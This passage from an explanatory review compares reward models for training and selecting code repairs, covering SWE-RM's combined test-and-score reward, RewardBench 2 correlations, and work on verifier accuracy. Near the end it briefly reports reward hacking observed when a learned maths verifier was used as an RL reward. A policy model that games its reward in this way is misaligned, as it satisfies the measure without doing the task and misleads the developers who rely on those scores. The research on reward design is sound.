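The 1:4 mix has the highest selection score, but its calibration error is more than twice that of the 2:1 mix. The selection scores differ by at most 2.4 points, or 12 of the 500 tasks, so they give little reason to prefer any of the mixes. Combining attempts by several models also gave better calibration than using another model's attempts alone. B's poor calibration therefore probably came from its mix of examples and its single source of attempts. But in these separate comparisons, neither factor changed AUC by more than 0.03, far less than the 0.095 gap between A and B.

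The final version of SWE-RM, trained on about 100,000 examples, raised Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified by choosing among 32 attempts. For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added its score, between 0 and 1, to a reward based on tests:

- 1 + score if the repair passes the tests
- −0.5 + score if the agent does not finish
- 0 + score otherwise

A repair that passes the tests gets a reward of at least 1 and one that fails gets at most 1, so the reward model cannot rank a failed repair above a successful one. It mainly ranks attempts with the same test result, which the tests cannot tell apart. With this combined reward, the policy model solved 54.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt, compared with 51.8% when it trained on test results alone. The 3-point improvement therefore comes from using the reward model alongside the tests rather than in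 place of them.

Shum and colleagues also tried SWE-RM without the tests, as well as a poorly calibrated reward model whose selection performance they describe as comparable. The table gives the results on four other benchmarks:

| Training reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM and tests | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
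| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone worked about as well as the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it led to faster progress at first but weaker results later. Shum and colleagues think errors in its scores caused this. The poorly calibrated model did far worse, but it was also trained on only 5,000 examples and had a lower AUC, so calibration may not be the main cause.

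### Correlations across many reward models

Experiments with two or five reward models cannot give a reliable correlation. The largest relevant study, *RewardBench 2* (2025), covers general-purpose reward models. Its benchmark tests whether a reward model can identify the one correct answer among four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection, averaged over seven tasks including HumanEval+.

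The researchers then used 17 of the reward models to train a policy model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm. Benchmark scores predicted the results much less well here. They helped to identify the weakest reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policy models, as long as they suited the policy model. Reward models built from a different starting model often failed to improve the policy model at all, even if they were among the best on the benchmark. Training the reward model on a different set of prompts also made the results worse. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well but reinforcement learning results badly.

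However, a reward model from the same family as the policy model does not necessarily work well in training. The Skywork model in Zhu and colleagues' table comes from the Qwen3-8B family, as does the policy model, but it was the worst training reward of the five. Training the reward model on the policy model's own programs may matter more.

Pairwise accuracy is an imperfect predictor even of best-of-N results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to choose better chatbot answers from 32 candidates, but models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

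*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) suggests another reason why accuracy predicts training results poorly. In its experiments, the variance of a reward model's scores for the policy model's answers correlated strongly with how much training improved the reward, while accuracy alone might not correlate with it. A reward model can rank every answer correctly but give them nearly equal scores, and the policy model then learns very slowly. GRPO largely removes this problem by dividing scores by their standard deviation within each group of answers, so the finding may matter less for the code experiments described here.

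*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. Its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Despite these gains, using the verifier as part of the reward in reinforcement learning brought little improvement over a simple rule-based check, and the researchers describe reward hacking during training.

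*RewardBench 2* advises developers to follow the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model with their own policy model and prompts, instead of downloading the reward model itself. CodeScaler's success fits this advice, since its preference pairs came from the 8B policy model it was later used to train. But training with CodeScaler also raised the 14B model's score more than training with the tests did, even though CodeScaler had not been trained on that model's programs.
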